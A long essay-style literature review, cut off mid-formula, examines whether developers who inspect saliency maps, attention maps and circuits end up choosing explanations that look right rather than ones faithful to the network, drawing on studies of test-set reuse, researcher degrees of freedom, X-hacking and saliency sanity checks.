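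In their 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues simulated how much reusing a test set can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63%, because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes.

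In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had happened in practice. By then, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for about a decade. The team built new versions of both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet one, which at first looks like severe overfitting.

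But newer models lost less accuracy than older ones. If the progress had been an illusion, they should have lost the most, since they came out of more rounds of tuning. The ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test sets went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, but they could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

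Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle splits each test set at random. Competitors see their scores on one part throughout the contest, and the other part decides the final ranking. Even in a contest with some 35,000 submissions, the two scores agreed closely. Among the top submissions, overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or splits that were not properly random, and the researchers suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

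Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of overfitting. First, researchers mostly build on a result only if it beats the previous best, which limits how much they learn from the test set. Second, the models they try may be so similar that they differ mainly in real quality. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops this second idea. Both explanations could apply to debugging, but similarity is a drawback for a developer who relies on rejection, because similar candidates also tend to share faults.

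Later work mostly supports this, with some qualifications. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automated searches over training settings, such as the size of each update step. About 60% of the searches showed no sign of overfitting to the score that guided them, but the rest showed some. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the rule against tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 models and compared the setting, out of 30, that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on separate validation data.

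Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set inflated accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 on a small language task. In 35 of 40 cases the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the top-ranked model never changed. They tried thirty settings, about as many as a patient developer might try by hand. But they chose all their settings at random, whereas a developer who is debugging uses each result to inform the next attempt. They warn that adjusting by hand in this way could lead to more overfitting.

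### Why explanations are a harder case

These studies suggest that people who choose among models by hand apply fairly weak selection pressure. They provide weaker evidence about explanations, partly because developers judge explanations on far fewer examples. A person might look at a few dozen saliency maps, whereas Roelofs and colleagues recommend 10,000 examples.

A more basic difference is that a new test set reveals overfitting only because someone knows the right answer for each new image, and explanations usually have no known right answer. A developer can run her network on new X-rays and look at the resulting maps, but she learns only whether they look as good as the old ones.

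A reused test set also misleads researchers through chance, because of the particular images it contains, whereas Yudkowsky worried about human raters' systematic errors. The history of test sets is evidence that a few dozen rounds of human choice exploit chance errors only a little, but it doesn't show how easily they exploit systematic ones.

One experiment let people's reactions to explanations choose the model. For *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) trained 500 decision trees on each of two datasets, one about whether mushrooms are poisonous and the other about whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. A decision tree is a flow chart of simple questions that ends in a prediction. The team kept only trees above an accuracy threshold, then showed some of them to machine learning researchers, who worked out what each tree would predict for a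 given case. A tree scored higher when people answered faster. After each round, a statistical model used the scores to pick the next tree to show.

Within ten rounds, response times had fallen by more than practice alone would explain. The process settled on trees with few questions and short paths for the mushroom data, and on trees that used few features of each person for the income data. The procedure had no built-in preference for either kind. Lage and colleagues also showed in simulations that optimising the wrong measure of simplicity can rank the truly best model far down the list. Human reactions can therefore steer the choice of model within a few rounds, in a direction that depends on the task.

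People here selected for ease of use, and they could hardly have selected for unfaithful explanations, because the decision tree was both the model and its explanation. A neural network needs a separate explanation, so Lage and colleagues fitted a small tree to imitate the network around a single input and required it to agree with the network on at least 90% of nearby test points. They tested this version only with computed scores, not human readers. Without a requirement like this, rewarding quick answers could favour trees that are easy to follow because they leave out much of what the network does.

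## The view that analysts select among explanations, not models

A developer can get a flattering explanation without changing her network, by changing the analysis until the result makes sense to her. On this view, the problem arises because she could run many defensible analyses that give different explanations, and she keeps one she finds believable.

This view is less pessimistic than Wentworth's, in which fixes turn visible faults into invisible ones. If analysts select only among explanations, the network's faults stay as they were, and another analyst could still find them. But the view also requires fewer assumptions, because it applies even to a developer who never lets an explanation influence training.

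### Researcher degrees of freedom

A conventional statistical test has a 5% chance of detecting an effect where there is none, called a false positive. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) pointed out that this chance rises when researchers try several analyses and report the one that found an effect. Researchers have to decide when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which groups to compare, and they rarely decide all of this beforehand. The paper calls these choices "researcher degrees of freedom".

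In about thirty articles that measured reaction times, for example, they found that researchers discarded responses as "too fast" below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these limits is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify whichever one she ends up with.

To see how much such choices matter, they simulated 15,000 experiments on random data with no real effect. A researcher who measured two related outcomes, and could report either one or their average, got a false positive 9.5% of the time. The rate was 7.7% for one who added ten observations per group whenever the first test found no significant effect, 11.7% for one who was free to adjust for gender, and 12.6% for one who was free to drop one of three conditions. A researcher who used all four freedoms got a false positive 60.7% of the time.

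They also ran a real experiment with 20 students, who listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track and then gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference. A song can't change anyone's date of birth, but each step of the analysis was legitimate on its own.

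None of this requires an intention to mislead. Simmons and colleagues blamed unclear rules combined with a wish for a particular result, since people facing an ambiguous choice tend to convince themselves that the convenient option is the correct one. *False-Positive Citations* (2018), by the same three researchers, recalls that they and many of their colleagues admitted to dropping variables, conditions or participants to reach significance. They had regarded this as a minor offence, like jaywalking, until the simulations showed how much damage it did.

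### One analysis can be enough

A developer who ran one saliency method, liked the map and moved on may still have selected among explanations. Gelman and Loken (2013) make a similar point about scientists in *The garden of forking paths*. They doubt that researchers regularly run test after test until something turns up. They think a researcher more often runs one reasonable analysis, but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. The false-positive rate depends on those other analyses too, even though nobody ran them.

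One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on redistributing wealth. The expected effect was not significant among the American participants when the researchers used the full questionnaire. The researchers then removed two questions as unreliable because the answers hardly correlated with the rest, and the effect became significant. Gelman and Loken accept that this decision may make perfect sense, but they point out that it depended on the data.

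The developer's single map can depend on the data in the same way. Suppose she runs Grad-CAM on her pneumonia detector and it highlights the lung, so she stops. If it had highlighted the metal marker, she might have reasoned that Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse for small objects and tried SHAP. Let *p* be the chance that any one method highlights the lung although the network actually relies on the marker. If she is prepared to try up to *k* methods, and their errors are independent, the chance that she ends up reassured is:

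1 − (1 − p)^k

With *p* at 20% and five methods to try, she has a 67% chance of getting a reassuring map. That figure applies whether the map comes on the first attempt or the fifth, because it covers every attempt she was prepared to make.

Real methods are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compares six common methods on the same models. On photographs, LIME and a widely used version of SHAP ranked the regions of an image in nearly the same order (correlation 0.90), so switching between them gives a developer little new to choose from. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

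The strength of the fault also matters. Gelman and Loken say that flexible analysis would do little harm where real differences are large and measurements are precise. Likewise, if a network relies on the marker so heavily that every method highlights it, the developer won't find a map that hides the fault.

### Many true explanations of one decision

A developer who has settled on a kind of explanation can still choose among several accurate ones. For example, a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the model's decision, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant. A single decision usually has many counterfactual explanations.

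*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that denies a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would have accepted a man of the same age, with the same job and an income of €28,000. It would also have accepted a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. A common rule is to report the alternative that changes the fewest features. That is the man, so the explanation reveals that gender matters. Another common rule is to put all the features on a comparable scale and report the nearest alternative. The 31-year-old woman is slightly closer (a distance of 1.025 against 1.044), so the explanation doesn't mention gender.

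Two different explanations of the same model can both be true. Hinns and colleagues count an explanation as cherry-picked if it is not the top choice under the rule the provider actually intended. But a lender who sees the candidate explanations first can announce whichever rule favours the one he likes. Even auditors with full access to the procedure often couldn't tell cherry-picked explanations from ordinary ones, because valid explanations differed from one another more than cherry-picking changed them.

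The lender in this example is hiding something, but a developer could make the same choice innocently because she compared the results of both rules and thought the second gave more sensible advice. An auditor would be no more likely to notice her choice than the lender's.

### Searching for a model with the right explanation

An analyst can widen her choice further by comparing finished models that predict about equally well. She then chooses among models only to choose an explanation, and she doesn't need to train any of them to look better. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) studied the potential extent of this practice. They use the term "X-hacking" for searching through models with acceptable accuracy until one yields an explanation that supports a conclusion chosen in advance.

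They took 23 tabular datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. For each, they trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on its default settings and used SHAP to find its most important feature. Then they ran a standard automated search for one hour. The search tried different data preparation methods, model types and settings, and aimed only for accuracy. Finally, they checked whether the random forest's top feature was still among the three most important features in the models that had beaten it.

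In about a third of the datasets, the search found no model more accurate than the default forest that pushed the feature out of the top three. In a similar share, nearly every more accurate model did. An analyst working on a dataset in the second group wouldn't need to look for a different explanation, since almost any improvement in accuracy would bring one. If she had stopped at the default forest, she would have reported an explanation that hardly any better model shared.

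The direction of an effect could change too. In a heart disease dataset, the search found several models that beat the baseline and made greater height look protective. The baseline and other models showed the opposite relationship or none. An analyst could publish any of these plots and defend her choice by citing the model's accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues then built a directed search for accurate models that gave little importance to a chosen feature. It used the results so far to decide which model to try next. They ran it for 12 hours on each of 92 features, the four most important in each of 23 datasets, and compared it with random search. The directed search was faster for most features, and for those it was about three times as fast on average. For 20 of the 92 features, neither search found an acceptable model. When the team asked only for a model that was at least as accurate as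 the baseline and moved the top feature out of the top three, the directed search succeeded within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, including 14 in less than six minutes.

Whether such a search can succeed depends largely on how much information the features share. Suppose a table lists people's heights once in centimetres and once in inches. A model can use either column, or some of each, and predict equally well, while SHAP divides the credit according to what the model used. In simulations with two overlapping features, Sharma and colleagues could move credit from one to the other without losing accuracy, but this became harder as they added noise and the features overlapped less. If all the features are independent, shifting importance between them always reduces accuracy.

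The experiments covered only tabular data, but chest X-rays are probably at the vulnerable end of this range, because so many parts of a film can reveal which hospital took it. If one network relied on the metal marker and another, equally accurate, relied on traces the scanner left in the lung region, a developer comparing their saliency maps would prefer the second, because its map would highlight the lung.

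Each set of SHAP values in these experiments may also be faithful to its own model. An analyst goes wrong when she treats the model she picked as evidence about the world, for instance by concluding that height protects the heart. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a review of 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME, classes this step as misuse. A developer who is debugging usually wants to know about her own network, so her risk is narrower. She may correctly learn that the network ignores gender but fail to check whether it uses occupation as a proxy for gender.

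Sharma and colleagues show what a search can find, but they present no evidence of X-hacking in practice. Few developers would program a search to minimise the importance of a feature. An undirected search is closer to ordinary work, since many developers already use automated tools to find an accurate model and then look at its explanation.

### One network, thousands of circuits

The cleanest test of this view holds the model fixed and varies only the analysis. Mahale did this with circuits, the parts of a network that researchers single out as responsible for a particular behaviour. Circuits are more detailed explanations than saliency maps.

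GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and 12 further blocks that process the information at each word. Researchers can draw these as a diagram with 32,491 connections. A popular test is to give the model a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and see whether it continues with "Mary". To find the circuit for this behaviour, a researcher estimates how much the answer would change if she replaced each connection's signal with an uninformative one. She then keeps as many of the most important connections as she needs to reproduce the behaviour well enough.

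The analyst has to make choices at each step. She could replace a signal with zero, with an average or with the signal from a different sentence. She could measure the behaviour by the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" or by its whole range of predictions. Someone also has to decide what counts as "well enough".

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, combined seven such choices, using only options that other researchers had published, and fixed the plan before running it. Of the 15,840 resulting specifications, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required standard. A simple program then turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each claim stated whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether it involved few or many components.

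Of all pairs of specifications, 73.2% gave different claims. The most common claim, given by 41.1% of specifications, was that the behaviour depended on many components, mainly in the early layers. The second most common, given by 28.5%, was that it depended on a few components, mainly in the late layers. An analyst who expected either answer could have found it with settings that a reviewer would accept. Mahale proposed that a claim should be fit for filing only if at least 80% of specifications support it, which was the most lenient standard he considered.

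Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, since a researcher would naturally describe a tiny circuit and a huge one differently. When Mahale removed size from the claims and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Agreeing only on how to measure the behaviour, the choice that most influenced the claims, would help less, leaving 59.4% of pairs in disagreement.

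The circuits seem to be different mechanisms rather than one mechanism described in different words. Half of all pairs shared no more than about 4% of their combined connections. The sentences that two circuits got right also overlapped hardly more than chance would predict, given each circuit's overall accuracy.

The discovered circuits were not arbitrary, though. They differed on the layers in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same size. Mahale notes that the study covers only one model and one task. He had planned to repeat it on a second small model but had not yet done so. The surviving specifications were also unbalanced, with about half using the same measure of behaviour.

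Such a grid also weights every combination equally, whereas researchers may cluster around a few popular defaults. These shared defaults would make them agree more often than the grid suggests, without making the popular answer more faithful.

### How people choose in practice

These studies show that analysts have many explanations to choose from. For the view to hold, analysts must also choose among them by appearance, and there is less evidence that they do.

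*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had come across a refused loan where one explanation counted a bankruptcy in favour of refusal and another counted it against refusal. This person said they could trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. The prediction was the same in both cases, so trust in the model depended on the choice of explanation.

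In the separate study of 25 practitioners, about a third of the reasons for preferring an explanation were based on intuition. Fourteen participants said they had encountered disagreements between explanations in their everyday work. Of these, seven settled them by personal rules, such as a favourite algorithm, and five had no way of settling them. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

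Having a favourite algorithm may protect a developer against choosing explanations by appearance. If she always uses SHAP, whatever it shows, she has in effect fixed her analysis in advance. Many participants reasoned like this, and more than half of the reasons given concerned the method rather than the explanation on the screen. Some participants cited a method's theory or recency, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Participants chose the common version of SHAP in 66.7% of its disagreements with other methods, but chose a simpler method called Gradient × Input in only 7.0% of its disagreements.

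A more recent survey suggests the same. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Respondents had mostly picked their method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), and only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. Neither reason depends on how a particular explanation turns out.

Appearance seems to matter more once the explanation exists. In the same survey, 44.1% had checked explanations against expert knowledge, 35.3% had used a quantitative measure, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it from their expectations. A mismatch with expert knowledge is the kind of result that leads a developer to try another setting, and 26.5% said the choice of settings was unclear to them. But the survey had no question about what people did after a mismatch. The sample is also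 small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

Selecting explanations by appearance also requires people to reject some of them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, found data scientists reluctant to do so. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, along with a tool for explaining it, and built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as can happen when someone fills in missing values with the average. The model then predicted high incomes for people aged 38, and the explanations showed a spike at that age.

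On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and only four people questioned the spike. They still rated their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0 out of 7. One wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense. This participant adjusted their own account to fit the explanation, but the view under discussion expects people to change an explanation that doesn't fit their account. A developer who accepts explanations this way stops after the first round, so she puts almost no selection pressure on them but also gains little from inspecting them.

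Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists, about half of whom saw scrambled explanations. The researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa. People who saw the scrambled version were as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and as willing to deploy the model, as people who saw the real one. One participant who saw scrambled charts wrote a sensible-sounding account of why education, marriage and race would predict a high income. More experienced participants tended to be more sceptical, although the correlation was weak.

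The scrambling's one effect was to lower people's confidence that the model was reasonable. They sensed that something was wrong and blamed the model, when only the explanation was at fault. The survey gave them no chance to change anything, but a developer who reacted the same way would alter a network that had not caused the problem.

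## Can a saliency or attention map look right without being right?

Preferring good-looking maps would do no harm if they almost always came from networks that work the way the maps suggest. The pessimistic view assumes that there are many easier ways to get a good-looking map than building such a network. The view that analysts select among explanations requires only one, switching to a method that produces better-looking maps. How easy that is depends on how the methods work.

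### How a gradient map is made

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it for images very close to the one in question:

score(image) ≈ w · image + b

Here w is the gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass computes all the entries, starting from the score for one answer, such as "pneumonia", and working back through the layers to the pixels. The saliency map shows the size of each entry but not its sign.

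The gradient is a real property of the network, but a map of it usually looks like speckle. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced a variant called Guided Backpropagation that gives much cleaner pictures. It changes what happens at units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In an ordinary backward pass, a signal gets through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive when the network processed the image. Guided Backpropagation also requires the signal itself to be positive.

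| Input to the ReLU | Signal arriving from the layer above | Signal sent on: gradient | Signal sent on: Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The second row makes the difference. A negative signal means that more activity in this unit would lower the score, so Guided Backpropagation discards the evidence against the answer. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see what units in the upper layers respond to, and compared methods by image quality. They recommended their method because it "produces sharper visualizations", while noting that it doesn't compute a true gradient.

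### Where the sharpness comes from

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyzes Guided Backpropagation in a small network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The network's many filters are small grids of weights that respond to image patches resembling them. The backward pass draws each patch of the map by adding up the filters that responded there, each multiplied by the signal passed back from the layer above. About half of those signals are negative, so in an ordinary gradient map the filters largely cancel and leave noise.

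Guided Backpropagation drops negative signals, so the filters that respond to a patch of the image reinforce one another. Each filter responds because it slightly resembles the patch, so the average of many filters looks like the patch, and the whole map looks like the original image. Nie and colleagues proved that with enough filters the map approximates the input image, whichever output it is meant to explain.

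A fairly small number of filters is enough because each filter is small. In the experiments, 64 filters gave a better picture than 70,000 units that each took the entire image as input.

When applied to a trained network, Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the image. The network's first filters typically respond to edges, so plain areas drop out, and later layers remove more of the background. The resulting map can easily look as though the network has picked out the object, even though the map depends little on which answer it is meant to explain. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen answers on each of 10,000 photographs, and the Guided Backpropagation maps differed far less than the gradient maps did. They also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network called it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the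 Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a way to test a saliency method without knowing the correct map. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and reran the method on the same image. If a map shows what the network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced.

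The researchers randomised each network's layers one after another, starting at the output, until nothing it had learned remained. The networks included Inception v3, a widely used classifier of photographs, and smaller ones trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, so those methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised.

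Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, multiply a gradient by the pixel values, so the image itself is a factor in the map. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked the map's pixels from most negative to most positive, the ranking lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as they randomised the model's top layers. Yet the outline of a bird was still visible after several more rounds of randomisation, so a developer who looked only at the picture could have missed the change.

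In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The researchers thought an analyst could also mistake the maps from Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input for legitimate ones.

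"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also applied an edge detector to the same photographs. This old image-processing tool marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network, yet its output looked strikingly like that of Guided Backpropagation. The paper warns that visual inspection alone can favour methods that produce compelling pictures but don't depend on the model. It didn't test the maps on a panel of readers, so the claim that people would find them convincing rests on the researchers' own judgement and on computed measures of similarity.

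### Criticisms of the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images may have determined the outcome. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so both a trained network and a random one might respond to it. Similar maps from the two networks therefore don't necessarily mean that the saliency method doesn't depend on the network.

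They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not be expected to single out. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In both tasks, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object, and Guided Backpropagation's maps differed from those of random networks.

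So Guided Backpropagation does more than detect edges. This fits the analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which the trained filters control which parts of the image get through. The method can show what those filters have learned to respond to, but on ordinary photographs it does little to explain why the network chose one answer over another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. They show that random noise would get an excellent score, because maps score higher for changing and noise changes completely every time. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be partly why they did so well.

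Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after. In networks with connections that carry signals around a layer, randomising a single layer hardly changed the output, so a faithful map should hardly change either. A method whose maps change more than this scores higher on the randomisation test, but may do so because it is less faithful.

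They also tested the maps by replacing the regions marked as most important, one by one, with a blurred copy and measuring how quickly the network's score fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, reversing the earlier result. It may have done so only because blurring the detailed parts of an object would probably hurt almost any classifier, whatever this one had relied on.

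Random noise can score well on tests that cover up parts of the image. Wang and Wang masked pixels in the order of importance given by Grad-CAM and then in random order. The network's performance fell faster with the random order, so by this measure the random order was a better explanation than Grad-CAM's.

None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a network has to depend on the network. Binder and colleagues would keep randomisation as a yes-or-no test of whether the map changes at all. A map that stays the same after the network's output has changed completely is suspicious, at least on tasks where a random network should give a different map. Passing the test means much less, because random noise would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless reports that its maps changed a lot under randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions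 are what the model sees.

### Choosing a method for its pictures

A developer can make her saliency maps sharper by switching from the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation, without changing her network. If a method largely redraws the input image, its chance of giving a reassuring map of a faulty network may depend more on the image than on the fault.

If researchers judge new methods by how clean their maps look, the field may come to prefer methods that behave like edge detectors. Automatic scoring doesn't necessarily prevent this. One popular score checks whether the brightest point of a map lies inside a box that people drew around the object, and Wang and Wang note that an edge detector would do well on it.

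There is less evidence that the field has favored methods that produce sharp maps. Springenberg and colleagues did recommend their method for its sharpness, but Grad-CAM also became a common choice, even though its maps are coarse and blurry. Practitioners say they mostly pick methods that are popular or easy to use.

A map that traces edges also looks convincing only for some images. A typical test photograph has one object in the middle of the frame, so highlighting its outline seems sensible. On a chest X-ray, the ribs and the metal marker have sharp edges too. An edge-tracing map might highlight the marker even if the network didn't use it, and the team would then spend time fixing a fault that didn't exist.

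People can also make saliency maps misleading on purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that researchers have shown they can deliberately alter the maps without changing the model's predictions.

### Is attention an explanation?

Attention maps may have this problem too, even though the network uses the weights they display. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether those weights also show which words mattered, mostly in networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then use attention to combine the results. On film reviews, the correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance was only 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

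Jain and Wallace then kept everything else in the network fixed and searched for different attention weights that gave the same prediction. In one negative review, the original attention focused on the word "waste". The search found weights that focused on "was" instead, and the network's prediction stayed the same. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They concluded that a map highlighting "waste" can't be trusted to show the reason for the prediction.

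Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that nobody had trained a network to produce Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention separately for each text, which disconnected it from the part of the network that computes it. An average film review in their data has 179 words, and the network reduces them to a single number, so we should expect many different weightings to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as an explanation of a prediction but don't claim it is the only one.

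They also checked whether the networks needed attention. Giving every word equal weight made little difference on three of the six datasets. For telling business news from world news, the F1 score fell from 0.964 to 0.960. When a network gains almost nothing from attention, the effect of swapping one set of weights for another is weak evidence about attention in general.

Next they trained whole networks to match an ordinary network's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the attention couldn't move as far from the original as when Jain and Wallace had set it freely for each text. To test whether the new attention weights were as informative as the original ones, they used each set in a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative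 ones. The original weights were also better on two other datasets, and there was practically no difference on the fourth.

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that alternative attention was harder to find under some training objectives than under others.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's result matters for the inspection loop because they were able to train the alternative networks. A developer who reads attention maps doesn't overwrite the attention weights by hand, but she may retrain her network, and different networks can make nearly the same predictions with different maps. However, these experiments looked for maps that were different, and "was" is a less sensible word to highlight than "waste", so they leave open whether training can make a map more convincing.

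### Training attention to look human

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, tried to do exactly that. They used three datasets in which people had highlighted the words that justified each label:

- e-SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs of sentences, and the network decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.
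- HateXPlain has about 15,000 training posts from social networks, labelled hateful, offensive or normal.
- Yelp-Hat has about 3,500 restaurant reviews for training and validation.

The networks were of the same general kind that Jain and Wallace had studied. Nguyen and colleagues added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + λ × attention loss

When λ is zero, the model is trained only to give the right answer. The researchers raised λ in steps to 0.1 and tried three versions of the attention loss. Sparsity regularisation penalises attention spread over many words. Supervision penalises attention that differs from the human highlights. Semi-supervision replaces those highlights with a rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives, because these make up more than half of the words people highlight. For posts and reviews, the rule also gives more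 weight to words that people highlighted often.

Nguyen and colleagues measured plausibility as the overlap between the attention map and the human highlights. Supervision and sparsity increased this overlap on all three datasets. The rule helped with sentence pairs and restaurant reviews but did little for hate speech, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. They conclude that they could make attention more plausible "to some extent" without losing accuracy.

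Supervision did, however, lower performance somewhat on the sentence pairs. The researchers attribute this to the annotators' instructions, because annotators often left words unmarked if they appeared in both sentences. Too much sparsity also did harm. At λ = 0.06, one map had shrunk to the word "with" in the first sentence and "rug" in the second, and the F-score on that dataset had dropped from 0.815 to about 0.793. Adding layers beneath the attention made the maps less plausible under all three versions. In preliminary trials with transformers, the researchers saw little hope of finding a single layer or attention head with plausible maps, so the result may not carry over to current language models.

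The study didn't measure faithfulness, and unchanged accuracy doesn't show that a map is faithful. This kind of network mixes information from the surrounding words into its record of each word before it applies attention. For example, if restaurant reviews that mention Tuesday are usually negative, the network may learn this spurious cue. It could then carry the information about "Tuesday" into its record of "terrible" and put all its attention on "terrible". The map would match what a person would highlight, but replacing "Tuesday" with "Friday" might still change the prediction. Jain and Wallace's results fit this account, since attention agreed much better with the gradient measure (0.65 instead of 0.37 on film reviews) in simpler networks that don't mix words before applying attention.

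Alternatively, training on human highlights may have made the networks rely more on the highlighted words, which is what researchers hope for when they use such highlights to fix a model. In that case, the maps improved for a good reason. The overlap scores can't distinguish the two cases, but they show that a map can look better without the model losing accuracy, so a developer who watches only accuracy may not notice when a map merely looks right.

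Nguyen and colleagues trained on thousands of human highlights, though, which puts far more pressure toward maps that look right than a developer does by glancing at some maps and retraining.

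## Does correcting the map correct the model?

When a developer repairs a network until its explanation maps look right, the benefit depends on how many of the repairs stop the network from relying on the wrong cues. Researchers have come close to measuring this by marking what a network should ignore, training it until its explanations no longer highlight those features, and then testing it on data where the unwanted cue no longer predicts the answer. In most of these experiments, the training directly penalizes explanations that highlight the marked features.

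### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, set out the basic method. A person marks the parts of each training input that should not affect the answer. Training then minimises the following quantity, adding up the first two terms over all the inputs:

loss = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ × ∂(Σₖ log pₖ)/∂xⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The term with yₖ rewards correct answers. Here pₖ is the probability that the network gives to answer k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The term with Aⱼ penalises the network for relying on pixels that the person marked as irrelevant. Aⱼ is 1 for those pixels and 0 for the rest, and the derivative is the gradient at pixel j, taken of the summed log-probabilities instead of one answer's score. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, a common precaution against overfitting. The constants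 λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

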